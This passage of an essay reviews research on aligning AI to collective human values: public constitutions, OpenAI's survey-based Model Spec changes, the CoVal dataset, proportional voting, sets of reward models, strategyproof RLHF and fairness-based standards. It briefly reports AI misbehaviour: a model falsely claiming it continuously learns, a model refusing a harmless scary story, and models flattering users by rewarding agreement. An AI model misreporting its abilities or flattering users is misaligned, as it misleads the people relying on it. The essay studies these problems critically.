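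The researchers then merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The resulting Public constitution had 75 principles. About half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution, which Huang and colleagues call the Standard constitution. The Public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

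Some statements failed because few people liked them, such as "AI should be an ordained minister". Others divided the two groups, including the seed statements that AI should put the common good above individual rights and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues had marked eight of their seed statements as potentially controversial, and only the one against conspiracy theories has a clear counterpart in the final text. Their statements on free speech, marginalised communities, historical injustice and support for democracy don't appear in it.

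Huang and colleagues take the low polarisation as a sign of common ground. On the median statement, the larger side led the smaller by 75 percentage points. But it is easy to agree that an AI should be respectful or honest, so this result may reflect the kind of statement people submitted more than how they would settle a hard case.

### How the public's model behaved

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

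| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo points) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo points) | 0 | 22 |

The only notable gap is in harmlessness, where the Standard model's lead of 22 Elo points means that raters would prefer it about 53% of the time. That difference was barely statistically significant. The Public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes.

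The Public model's answers to opinion polls were slightly less like those of Americans, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the political spectrum, even though it was trained on Americans' principles. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, in keeping with principles about being impartial. People may reasonably want a chatbot not to take sides on issues they have strong views about themselves.

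Other differences followed the wording of the principles. The Public model explained why the moon landing was real, while the Standard model said it had no view. The Public model refused to tell a scary story about death, and its constitution includes "Choose the response that is least scary". It also said it was designed to "continuously learn and improve", whereas the Standard model said it couldn't improve over time. One of the public's principles favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". Participants presumably wanted an AI that learns from its mistakes, but this wording rewards responses for sounding as if the AI does. Huang and colleagues chose these prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how common such effects are. The study also didn't directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

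### OpenAI's survey and who had the last word

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the company's existing Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably want different behaviour, ranked four answers to each and explained the ranking. Participants didn't have to read the Spec. The researchers then gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same answers. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

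The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's views. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, so its rankings might have matched people's quite often without the Spec. Running the model again without the Spec would show how much the Spec contributed.

The researchers turned disagreements into proposed amendments in two ways. First, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to participants'. Second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some points that the automated method missed, such as the importance of indirect signs of suicidal intent, but reading every response by hand would not work for a much larger survey.

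The proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, lists three outcomes:

- OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns, as long as it doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics.
- Many participants wanted more political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI declined because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale.
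- Many participants wanted the models to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change until it had done more work on safeguards.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account. In October 2025, OpenAI said that it would allow erotica for adults after all, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*. OpenAI kept its position on political targeting, and in June 2026 its rules still prohibited using its models to write campaign messages for particular individuals or groups of voters.

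OpenAI therefore made the final decision on the amendments. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final text. The survey's participants didn't vote on the amendments, and the researchers didn't ask them whether the wording matched what they meant.

Some kind of review is reasonable. Participants gave preferences on specific prompts, not on wider effects on society, so they had little reason to consider what might happen if a campaign sent a different message to every voter. But the political clarification kept to a principle OpenAI already held, and the company's judgement prevailed on both proposals that would have loosened its limits. The survey therefore served as advice to the company, a weaker role than choosing the target.

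### CoVal and its two versions of the crowd

Participants in OpenAI's survey also judged what a good answer to each prompt should do. They rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could write and rate their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the results as *CoVal*, a dataset with 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

The full version keeps criteria that conflict. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants wanted the answer both to state a clear moral objection and to keep a neutral tone without scolding the manager.

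The core version contains up to four criteria per prompt. A language model, with some human review, merges similar criteria and picks the non-conflicting ones with the highest average ratings. For the hiring prompt, the core criteria are to warn about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women leaders and avoid encouraging job advertisements aimed at men. The core version drops both the moral objection and the neutral tone, so it no longer shows that people wanted two different things.

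The two versions also score answers differently. With the core version, an answer's score is the share of criteria it meets. The full version gives more weight to criteria with higher ratings or more raters:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{met}} \bar r_i\, n_i^{1/4}}{\text{highest achievable total}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the average rating of criterion $i$ and $n_i$ is the number of people who rated it. The fourth root makes extra raters count for less and less. Only its author rated each criterion that a participant wrote, so one author's 10 adds 10 points, the same as a ready-made criterion with an average rating of 5 from 16 people (5 × 2). A single enthusiast can therefore have a good deal of influence on the full score.

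### Why 60% and .75 can both be right

To test these scores, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people, 685 from the original survey and 297 new, to rank answers to 140 of the prompts. Each person ranked three answers to a prompt: the original crowd's favourite, a rewrite that used the criteria, and a rewrite that aimed only to be more helpful and clear.

Individual raters preferred the higher-scoring of two answers just over 60% of the time. The researchers also averaged each answer's rank across raters to produce a single crowd ranking. The full version's scores ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd ranking, and the core version's scores did so for 76%.

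The figures differ because individuals disagree with the crowd. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the more popular answer in every pair, and the score identifies that answer in 75% of pairs. The score then predicts an individual's choice correctly 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). Even a score that always matched the crowd would reach only 70%. The 75% figure measures how well the criteria recover the average view, so a particular user can expect accuracy closer to 60%.

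The scores had done worse on the original answers, agreeing with the crowd on only .61 of pairs for the full version and .58 for the core version. This is surprising because the people who wrote the criteria had seen those answers. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of answers are hard to compare, but the gap suggests the .75 may not carry over to other answers.

The core version matched the crowd's order about as well as the full one, and the two versions agreed on about 90% of pairs. The discarded criteria may still matter, because the test compares the scores with an average, which can hide a split, as it did in the town with the council's assistant. A criterion that half the raters love and half hate would be unlikely to reach the core list, even though it would show which answers half the group would dislike.

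The core version can also favor one side of a disagreement. In another prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Under the core criteria, the model should avoid expressing personal opinions but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent with traditional religious beliefs would probably object to that affirmation, and the core version doesn't show how many participants would agree with that parent. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among the people they surveyed.

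### Principles from people's reasons

Earlier researchers tried to work out principles from people's choices alone. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model generates principles that might explain a set of choices, and the researchers keep those that predict the choices best. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, argue that choices aren't enough to identify the principles behind them, because the same choice can have several explanations.

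In one example, a user writes a sentence with two nonsense words, "flurk" and "glooben". One answer asks the user to rephrase in English. A longer answer names the two unfamiliar words and asks for more context. An annotator preferred the longer answer, writing that the short one seemed snarky and dismissive. Without that written reason, the preference might suggest a principle about giving more detail.

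Bell and colleagues therefore start from the reasons people write for choosing one answer over another. A language model turns each reason into one or more general principles, the researchers group similar principles, and the model summarises each group. The researchers keep the summaries that best predict people's choices. Reasons for choosing between ordinary answers rarely mention serious harm, because current models seldom give harmful answers. Fairness came up in 0.7% of these reasons, compared with 11.5% of responses to a survey asking which values AI should follow. The final constitution takes five principles from the reasons and five from the survey.

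Bell and colleagues showed 51 people this constitution and one the researchers had produced with the older method. Forty-one preferred the new constitution for themselves, and 10 preferred the old one. For governing AI across the United States, the split was 40 to 10, with one tie.

The new constitution also drew on the values survey and the old one didn't, so that result doesn't show that people's reasons are a better source of principles than their choices. The survey may account for most of the difference. All 70 explanations that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred the new constitution. Repeating the comparison with the survey left out of both constitutions would test the value of reasons directly.

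Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, and the new constitution's advantage disappeared. The only statistically significant difference was in fairness, where the older method's principles scored slightly higher. Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution as a whole. One participant, for example, preferred the new constitution because the other didn't address misinformation, and nobody could notice that gap from reading a single principle. This is also a problem for Polis, whose users vote on separate statements rather than the finished text.

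Bell and colleagues call their constitution a candidate because automated scores chose its principles, which the people who gave the input had never seen. They want developers to let those people discuss and ratify the text before training a model on it.

### Disputes that an agreed text leaves open

Filtering for consensus removes divisive statements, but users still ask the model about those subjects. The Public constitution has no principle on whether the common good should outweigh individual liberty, so the model's answer to a question about compulsory vaccination will depend on other principles and on the rest of its training. The agreed principles can also conflict. One is to choose the response that is "as helpful to the user as possible", and another is to choose the "least harmful" response. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model and acknowledge that these decisions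 need much more human input.

Filtering out divisive principles stops the larger group from imposing them, which is a good reason to have the filter. The developer could still publish the disputed statements next to the agreed ones, so everyone could see which questions the group had not settled.

People can also accept the same principle and apply it differently. The Model Spec says that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, and OpenAI admits that different readings of this guideline would produce different rankings of the same answers. The company compares the Spec to a written constitution, which needs case law to settle what it means in practice. The Spec therefore includes short examples of hard cases, usually with one answer that follows a principle and one that breaks it.

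A group could vote on examples like these along with the principles. The five adults could vote on how long it is "necessary" to keep a guest's conversation or a forgotten shopping list. OpenAI reports that its staff can often reach real consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely enough, though people who work for one company probably agree more easily than the residents of a town. CoVal's criteria avoid vagueness by applying to one prompt each, but they give a model no guidance on new prompts.

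### Choosing principles in proportion

Bachmann and colleagues object that Collective Constitutional AI "provides no formal guarantees" about how it treats the people who take part. They propose choosing a constitution by multi-winner voting, which social choice theorists study as a way to elect committees. Voters would elect principles to the constitution as they would elect candidates to a committee. Some of these voting rules guarantee proportionality, which means roughly that a group with 40% of the voters gets to choose about 40% of the principles.

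Suppose a council wants five principles for its assistant. Sixty residents approve of five principles that favour remembering what people tell it, and the other 40 approve of five that favour forgetting. If the council counts approvals, it chooses all five of the majority's principles. Under group-aware consensus, all ten principles score zero, because one group or the other rejects each of them.

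Proportional approval voting, a multi-winner rule, gives a result between these extremes. A resident who approves of $k$ of a constitution's principles adds $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k}$ points to that constitution's total, and the constitution with the most points wins. A constitution with five principles for remembering scores 137 points, one with four for remembering and one for forgetting scores 165, and one with three for remembering and two for forgetting scores 170, the highest possible total. The last one wins because a second principle for the minority adds half a point for each of 40 people (20 points), while a fourth for the majority would add only a quarter of a point for each of 60 (15 points).

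Bell and colleagues group the survey responses with a proportional method, which gives each sufficiently large set of similar views its own group. But they then keep only the five groups whose members are most alike, so the guarantee may not hold for the final constitution.

Proportionality also works less well for principles than for politicians. Politicians can bargain with each other, but a constitution with three principles for remembering and two for forgetting may contradict itself, and the developer or the model would have to decide which to follow. Proportionality makes more sense when the principles cover different subjects, so that one group can get its way on memory and the other on how readily the assistant contacts the police. Bachmann and colleagues don't propose a specific voting rule or report a trial, so it isn't clear how often a proportional constitution would be consistent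 enough to train on.

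## Keeping several targets instead of one

A constitution that gives each group its share of the principles is one target for everybody. If people still disagree after thinking about a question, developers can instead keep several targets, or train one model to represent all the views. Researchers call this pluralistic alignment.

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue that the disagreement RLHF treats as noise shows what different users want. They add that many societies value the acceptance of competing views for its own sake, and that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) draws on value pluralism, the philosophical view that there are several basic values that can't be converted into a single master value. If that is right, no single score can be the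 correct target, however well developers fit it.

### Three forms and one question about streets

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways for a model to be pluralistic:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable.
- Steerable pluralism: the model faithfully follows a perspective that somebody has specified.
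- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as the people in some population would.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of work published up to October 2026, illustrates all three with the question of whether a hypothetical city should expand car-free streets. In the city, 50% of people want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

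An Overton-pluralistic answer should describe all three positions. Coverage is the share of people's positions that appear in the answer, and validity is the share of positions in the answer that people actually hold. If a model describes both kinds of expansion, leaves out current access, and adds a ban on every vehicle, which nobody supports, its coverage and validity are both two thirds. Without the validity test, a model could score well by listing every position it can generate.

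Someone has to decide which positions count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support. They warn that choosing the range of positions badly produces false balance, which makes a fringe view look as respectable as a well-supported one. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, a benchmark that takes its reference opinions from natural crowd discussions. Covering the range of views is also different from sounding neutral. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation between a model's coverage of views and its political neutrality.

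Wu and Bodhwani test steerable pluralism by adding a condition, such as prioritizing access for people with limited mobility, and checking whether the answer follows it coherently. If the condition names a group, the answer has to match what members of that group say. Suppose 70% of residents with limited mobility want exemptions, and a model chooses exemptions 30% of the time by default but 100% of the time when told to answer as one of these residents. The instruction shifts its answer by 70 points but only reduces its error from 40 points to 30.

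Distributional pluralism requires the model's answers to match the 50%, 30% and 20% shares. A common measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|.$$

A model that always recommends exemptions has a distance of ½(.5 + .7 + .2) = .7. One that splits its answers evenly between the two kinds of expansion has a distance of only .2, but it never gives the answer that one person in five supports. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking for missing answers as well as measuring the total distance.

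### Why the reference group needs a name

The 50%, 30% and 20% could describe the city's residents, its voters, or everyone who drives in from the suburbs. A claim that a model matches "people's views" can't be tested until someone specifies which people. Sorensen and colleagues also ask whose distribution of answers a general chatbot like ChatGPT should match.

Even a named population can hide a problem. If everyone belongs to exactly one subgroup $g$, and $w_g$ is that subgroup's share of the population, then the population's answers are a weighted mixture of the subgroups' answers:

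$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_g w_g\, P(y \mid x, g).$$

Very different subgroup answers can add up to the same total. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and the model gets both groups' answers backwards.

| | People who choose the option | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% |
| Both groups together | 50% | 50% |

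The total variation distance is zero for the whole population but 0.6 for each group, so someone who tested the model only on the whole population would find no error.

Testing smaller groups is the obvious remedy, but each group soon has too few people for a precise estimate. Suppose a town surveys 1,000 residents and divides them by two genders, six age bands and five religions. The 60 groups then average about 17 people each, and a result of 50% from 17 people has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. Researchers can use information from similar groups to estimate each group's views, as in multilevel regression and poststratification, provided they state their assumptions.

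Narrow labels also encourage stereotyping. A model told to answer as an elderly Catholic woman may exaggerate its associations with those words. Wu and Bodhwani suggest including questions on which the groups barely differ, because a model that produces large differences there is inventing them. Of the 29 works in their survey that specify both a form of pluralism and a real reference group, only four test coverage of views, and all four use a whole population, so a town would find no established test of whether an assistant covers the views of its older residents.

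### Sets of reward models

Before their survey of the field, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, proposed replacing the single reward model with a small weighted set. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every two answers, the reward models that prefer $y$ carry the same total weight as the share of people who prefer $y$:

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(y) > r_j(z)\big] = P(y \succ z).$$

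For the five adults with the home assistant, two reward models are enough to reproduce every vote share. The first has a weight of .6 and ranks the options A (delete at once), B (keep for a day), C (keep for a month). The second has a weight of .4 and ranks them B, C, A. Fitting the models requires several judgements per pair and the actual vote counts, not just the majority's choice, but it doesn't require a record of who made which comparison.

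A small set of reward functions can represent a large population. If you draw $k$ people at random and use their reward functions, the expected squared error in any vote share is at most $1/(4k)$, however large the population, just as in an opinion poll. With 25 reward functions, the typical error is at most 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, so no practical method can be expected to find one every time.

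Their training method fits one reward model to the vote shares, fits the next to the remaining error, and adjusts the weights after each addition. On four public datasets, sets of two to four models predicted vote shares on new prompts better than any single deterministic model could, and the gains tapered off at around six models. The single model is a rather weak baseline, though, because it is treated as predicting that everyone prefers its higher-scoring answer. A Bradley–Terry model also predicts percentages, but the comparison ignores them.

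The reward models in the set needn't correspond to real groups of people. Suppose half a household ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly. The same happens if the two halves rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, although half the household now puts B first and nobody puts A first. Pairwise comparisons alone can't distinguish these households, so it would be risky to label one reward model "the young" and another "the old".

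Developers can train a language model on each reward model. They can then show users all the models' answers, merge the answers into one, let each user pick a model, or draw a model at random according to the weights. Halpern and colleagues don't recommend this for everything. They think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested or sensitive issues.

Other methods try to cover the views with fewer models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives. The earlier Modular Pluralism system combined models of different communities and needed another model to summarise their outputs.

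### Giving each faction its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want each faction to influence a model's answers in proportion to its size. A faction here is everyone with the same favourite. Its size can't be read off the comparisons, but they do set a ceiling. Everyone whose favourite is B prefers B in every comparison, so the faction can't be larger than the share of people who choose B in its worst match-up. The method gives each option a probability proportional to this ceiling:

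$$u(y) = \min_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z), \qquad \pi(y) = \frac{u(y)}{\sum_z u(z)}.$$

In the five-person household, A's worst result is .6, B's is .4 and C's is 0. These ceilings add up to 1, so the model chooses A 60% of the time, B 40% of the time and C never, which exactly matches each faction's share of the household.

This method doesn't always give every faction its fair share. In the two households that nobody can tell apart, each of the three options has a ceiling of .5, so each gets a third of the answers. Each real faction makes up half its household, so a third of the answers is only two thirds of its fair share. Kim and colleagues prove that with $M$ options, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee every faction more than $2/M$ of its share. With three options that limit is two thirds, so no such method could guarantee these factions more.

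Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule. Under majority rule, the model must always choose a Condorcet winner if there is one, which leaves nothing for people with another favourite. Kim and colleagues therefore include a setting that gradually moves the model from proportional shares to the majority's choice. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. At the most proportional setting, every film got at least 49% of its faction's share, and the model's choices beat a randomly chosen film in 60% of comparisons. RLHF's choices won 78% of theirs, but at least one faction got nothing.

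The results for language models are weaker. With simulated preferences over ten colours, the worst-treated faction got only 9% of its share, and the win rate fell from 86% under standard training to 62%. On ordinary prompts, where GPT-4.1 simulated people who wanted different styles, the worst-treated faction got 50% of its share, compared with 38% under standard training. The mathematics is clear enough, but a developer who used the method today would get results well short of proportional.

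### Modelling each person

A developer could also give everyone a personal reward model, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists among the methods for steerable pluralism. But it is difficult to learn enough about each person. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of information for predicting individuals' ratings. Demographic details helped little, except in a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation was informative. A person's earlier ratings helped most. A language model could condense those ratings into a short written description of the person's values, called a value profile, and keep more than 70% of the useful information. The person could also read the profile and object to it.

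People may also fall into fewer types than expected. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues grouped raters into clusters, with one shared profile per cluster. For judgements of toxic language and for American political opinions, two clusters kept more than half of the useful information, and eight did about as well as a separate profile for each person. Clusters worked less well for hate speech and moral dilemmas.

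Predicting individuals is still hard. Sorensen's dissertation describes a system that won a 2025 competition on this task. When it predicted whether a particular person would find an online exchange ironic, it was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common answer. It did much better on sarcasm and paraphrases. A household assistant that relied on its guess about each member could often be wrong about settings that people find ambiguous.

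### Misreporting, and why a random draw removes the incentive

A's supporters could win under pooled scoring by lying about C, and lying can help under other rules too. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem says that under any rule that involves no chance, some member can sometimes do better by lying, unless the rule always follows one particular person or only ever chooses between two fixed options. A lie can help by weakening the main rival to that member's favourite.

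*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that existing methods for diverse groups, including MaxMin-RLHF, give judges an incentive to misreport their preferences. With one welfare-maximising method, a single dishonest judge can destroy almost all the achievable welfare. In the paper's example, a judge who disagrees with everybody else pretends to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about. Any method that completely removes this incentive can, in the worst case, achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, where $k$ is the number of judges.

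Kleine Buening and colleagues reach a compromise by taking the median of the judges' estimated weights on each feature, using cautious estimates where data are scarce. If a device averaged the storage times people asked for, someone who wanted five days could ask for 30 and pull the average up. With a median, asking for 30 has the same effect as asking for any other number above the middle value. Some incentive to lie remains, but it shrinks as each judge makes more comparisons. However, this guarantee assumes that the model can adjust every feature independently, which seems unlikely for text because shortening an answer usually makes it less thorough.

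Drawing a member at random and following that person's wishes is simpler. In the household, this gives A three fifths of the time and B two fifths, whereas a maximal lottery would always give A. Members can't gain by lying, because a member's report matters only if they are drawn, and it is then followed exactly, so a false report can only make the result worse for them.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* analyzes this procedure when each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features and the model chooses between two answers at a time. It proves that nobody can gain by misreporting and that, if everyone has the same preferences, the model does what they all want. It also proves that a developer can use a single model instead of a separate one for each person. The model's answers are already partly random, and with the right parameters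 that randomness gives every person the same expected welfare as the draw, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. Finding those parameters requires knowing roughly what questions users will ask.

Ordinary RLHF is closely related to choosing a member at random. If the training questions resemble the ones users ask, the fitted model has the same average effect on welfare as having a random judge answer each question. If the judges are also perfectly consistent and everyone is equally likely to judge every question, RLHF becomes a random choice of member, and nobody gains by lying. Lying helped A's supporters in the earlier example because the household had three options and the device always picked the one with the highest score, whereas here the model picks between two answers with the probabilities it has learned. A developer who optimises hard for the score loses this protection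 against lying.

Random choice ignores how much people care. Suppose nine residents slightly prefer one street plan and the tenth would be badly hurt by it. The draw selects that plan nine times in ten. The paper proves that random choice can be arbitrarily worse than the best option, measured by the gain over tossing a coin. But in its four datasets of real preferences, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, random choice lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare. Some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data still ended up worse off than if the model had picked answers by coin toss, as some also did under RLHF and under the rule that maximised total welfare.

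### One thermostat and one street plan

The main objection to keeping several targets is that many groups need one decision. Suppose three housemates want the thermostat at 18, 20 and 23 degrees. An assistant could describe all three preferences fairly, but it can set only one temperature at a time. If it followed whoever spoke last, the housemates would keep overriding each other. It could choose each temperature a third of the time, in proportion to the housemates' preferences, but none of them asked for that. Similarly, a city assistant can explain every position on car-free streets, but the builders need one plan.

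I think this objection is right about shared decisions. Sorensen and colleagues say that randomness is undesirable when developers need tight control over what a model does. Wu and Bodhwani accept that a system with several components still needs a rule for combining them, and that the right weights depend on the purpose. Weighting by population reflects how common each view is, but protecting a minority may require different weights. Equal weights can also mislead, because splitting one view into two nearly identical components doubles its influence, much as near-duplicate answers distort pooled scores.

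Postponing that choice can still be worthwhile. A household that keeps its members' targets separate can see who loses under each rule, and can change the rule without asking everyone for their preferences again. Some decisions can also be divided. Each bedroom can have its own temperature, and a city can close a street to cars only on Sundays. But people have to agree on the division, and it doesn't always work. If each adult had a personal assistant with its own recording rule, an assistant set to keep recordings for a month would still record the housemate who wanted instant deletion. Separate targets suit advice, drafting and other uses where one person's choice doesn't affect the others.

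### Personalisation and echo chambers

Even there, critics worry that a model fitted to one person will keep confirming what that person already thinks. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* counts personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism, but Wu and Bodhwani treat it separately, because predicting one user's preferences well doesn't show that a system represents disagreement across a population. Their distinction seems useful here, because an assistant could please all five adults individually and leave each of them unaware that the others disagree.

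Halpern and colleagues reply that developers should keep the set of reward models small, so that nobody gets a model tailored to every one of their opinions. They also prove that developers can remove the models furthest from the population's judgements with a limited loss of calibration. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues propose clusters for a similar reason, and add that clusters may ease worries about privacy, since the system needn't infer a detailed profile of each user.

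These measures limit how extreme or intrusive a personal model can become, but they do little to stop users from hearing only one side. With two reward models, one for each political party, users could pick their own party's model and never see the other's arguments. Combining two of the forms might be a better safeguard, so that an assistant follows its user's perspective but also mentions what others in the household or town want. Neither paper measured whether people's opinions changed after using a personalised model, so we can only guess how large the danger is and how much a small set reduces it.

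## Replacing preferences with fair standards

Pooled scores, votes and sets of reward models all start from what people prefer. Some philosophers and AI researchers think this is a mistake, because preferences are at best evidence about how a system should behave. They argue that developers should instead aim for standards people could accept as fair.

### Standards that fit the job

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the usual view "preferentist". It argues that people build their preferences out of values, reasons and social norms, so the preferences they report depend heavily on what they are asked about.

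Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that writes stories in breach of copyright, and most say yes. Adding up those answers measures enjoyment, but not whether the same users think developers should build such a model once they consider the law and the writers whose work is protected. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. They also suggest giving more weight to the people a text would harm when judging whether it is harmful, because those people tend to know more about its effects. Most annotators may miss an antisemitic trope, for example.

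Under this proposal, each system should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should act as a good assistant would. Such an assistant admits that it may not know what its user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, and refuses to harm other people on the user's behalf. RLHF already works partly this way, because annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally like it.

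Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on a limited set of rules more easily than on a common scale for everyone's welfare. If people can't agree, each can run their own system where it would barely affect anyone else. For the remaining cases, developers could work out what the parties would agree to if they bargained.

The role of a household assistant settles some questions. It presumably rules out letting one adult secretly listen to another's recordings, even if three of the five want that. But a good assistant could delete recordings at once or keep them for a day, so the household would still have to choose.

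### Treating competing claims fairly

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling criticise two other common targets: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither gives a system enough guidance when it affects several parties. They also think the usual justification for these targets is the wrong kind, because it ignores the need to justify the system to everyone it affects, including people who disagree about what is valuable. They propose aligning AI with principles chosen through a fair process. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* likewise held that the task is to find principles people can endorse on reflection despite their moral differences, rather than to discover the true morality.

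One candidate for a fair process is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested it in five studies with 2,508 participants (*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, 2023). In a wood-gathering game, some players had many trees on their land and others had few. Participants chose whether an AI helper should maximise the group's total harvest or help the worst-off players. Those who didn't know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often, and were more likely to stand by that choice afterwards. Concern for fairness explained participants' choices better than political views or attitudes to risk.

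The experiment shows that the veil shifts people's choices but doesn't make everyone choose alike. Harsanyi thought a rational person behind the veil would pick the option with the higher average, which is instant deletion (A) in the second set of household intensities. Rawls thought such a person would guard against the worst position, which favours storage for a day (B).

*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on algorithmic decisions, argues for using some randomness so that weaker claims still have a chance. It builds on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Unlike drawing a member at random, this gives people with stronger claims better odds, but somebody has to judge how strong each claim is. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the same difficulty about any rules that define what each party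 may claim, since somebody has to write them. It says the rules should come from fair public deliberation and expresses hope that more participatory ways of doing this will develop.

### A floor that no preference can lower

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, distrust both merged preferences and negotiation. They argue that a fair procedure may endorse bad values if the negotiators hold them. They want developers to train every system to a fixed minimum standard, which is to be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and the rule of law. People's differing values can shape any behavior that meets this standard.

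Their main evidence is that training on approval works against these aims. People say they want accurate answers, but they tend to reward answers that agree with them. Typical survey respondents in rich countries underestimate the share of the world's children who are vaccinated, and a model that learns from their approval may repeat the error. Kazeev and Phan would instead check accuracy against the facts, for example by scoring a model's forecasts.

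Under these standards, competence is the goal and the other three requirements are constraints, so no gain in usefulness can justify a lie. An assistant may write a persuasive sales pitch, but it may not invent a customer's testimonial or exaggerate a treatment's benefits to keep a patient taking it. If no useful answer satisfies the constraints, the assistant should refuse. If a law requires it to leave something out, it should leave out as little as possible and disclose the omission where it can. If a law compels it to assert a falsehood and doesn't allow silence, the developer must obey or leave the market.

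Preferences still have some influence on this floor. Kazeev and Phan defend it as the standard people aspire to on reflection, and they accept making it somewhat less strict because users would abandon an assistant that scolded them. In a household, the floor would stop parents from having the assistant lie to a teenager about whether it reports to the parents, but it wouldn't determine how long to keep recordings. Where people dispute the goal itself, Kazeev and Phan treat the choice as a legitimate trade-off between values, so the developer still needs an aggregation rule.

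### When the group's wishes concern one person

Members of a group also have preferences about one another. Four of five housemates might want an assistant to correct the fifth's manners, and that wish is part of what the group wants. A post on the forum LessWrong, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, argues that any AI that does what a group wants is therefore dangerous to individuals. It considers a powerful AI that takes its goals from billions of people and faces no limits on what it can do to them. It assumes that the AI reads everyone's wishes perfectly, so any harm comes from the target itself.

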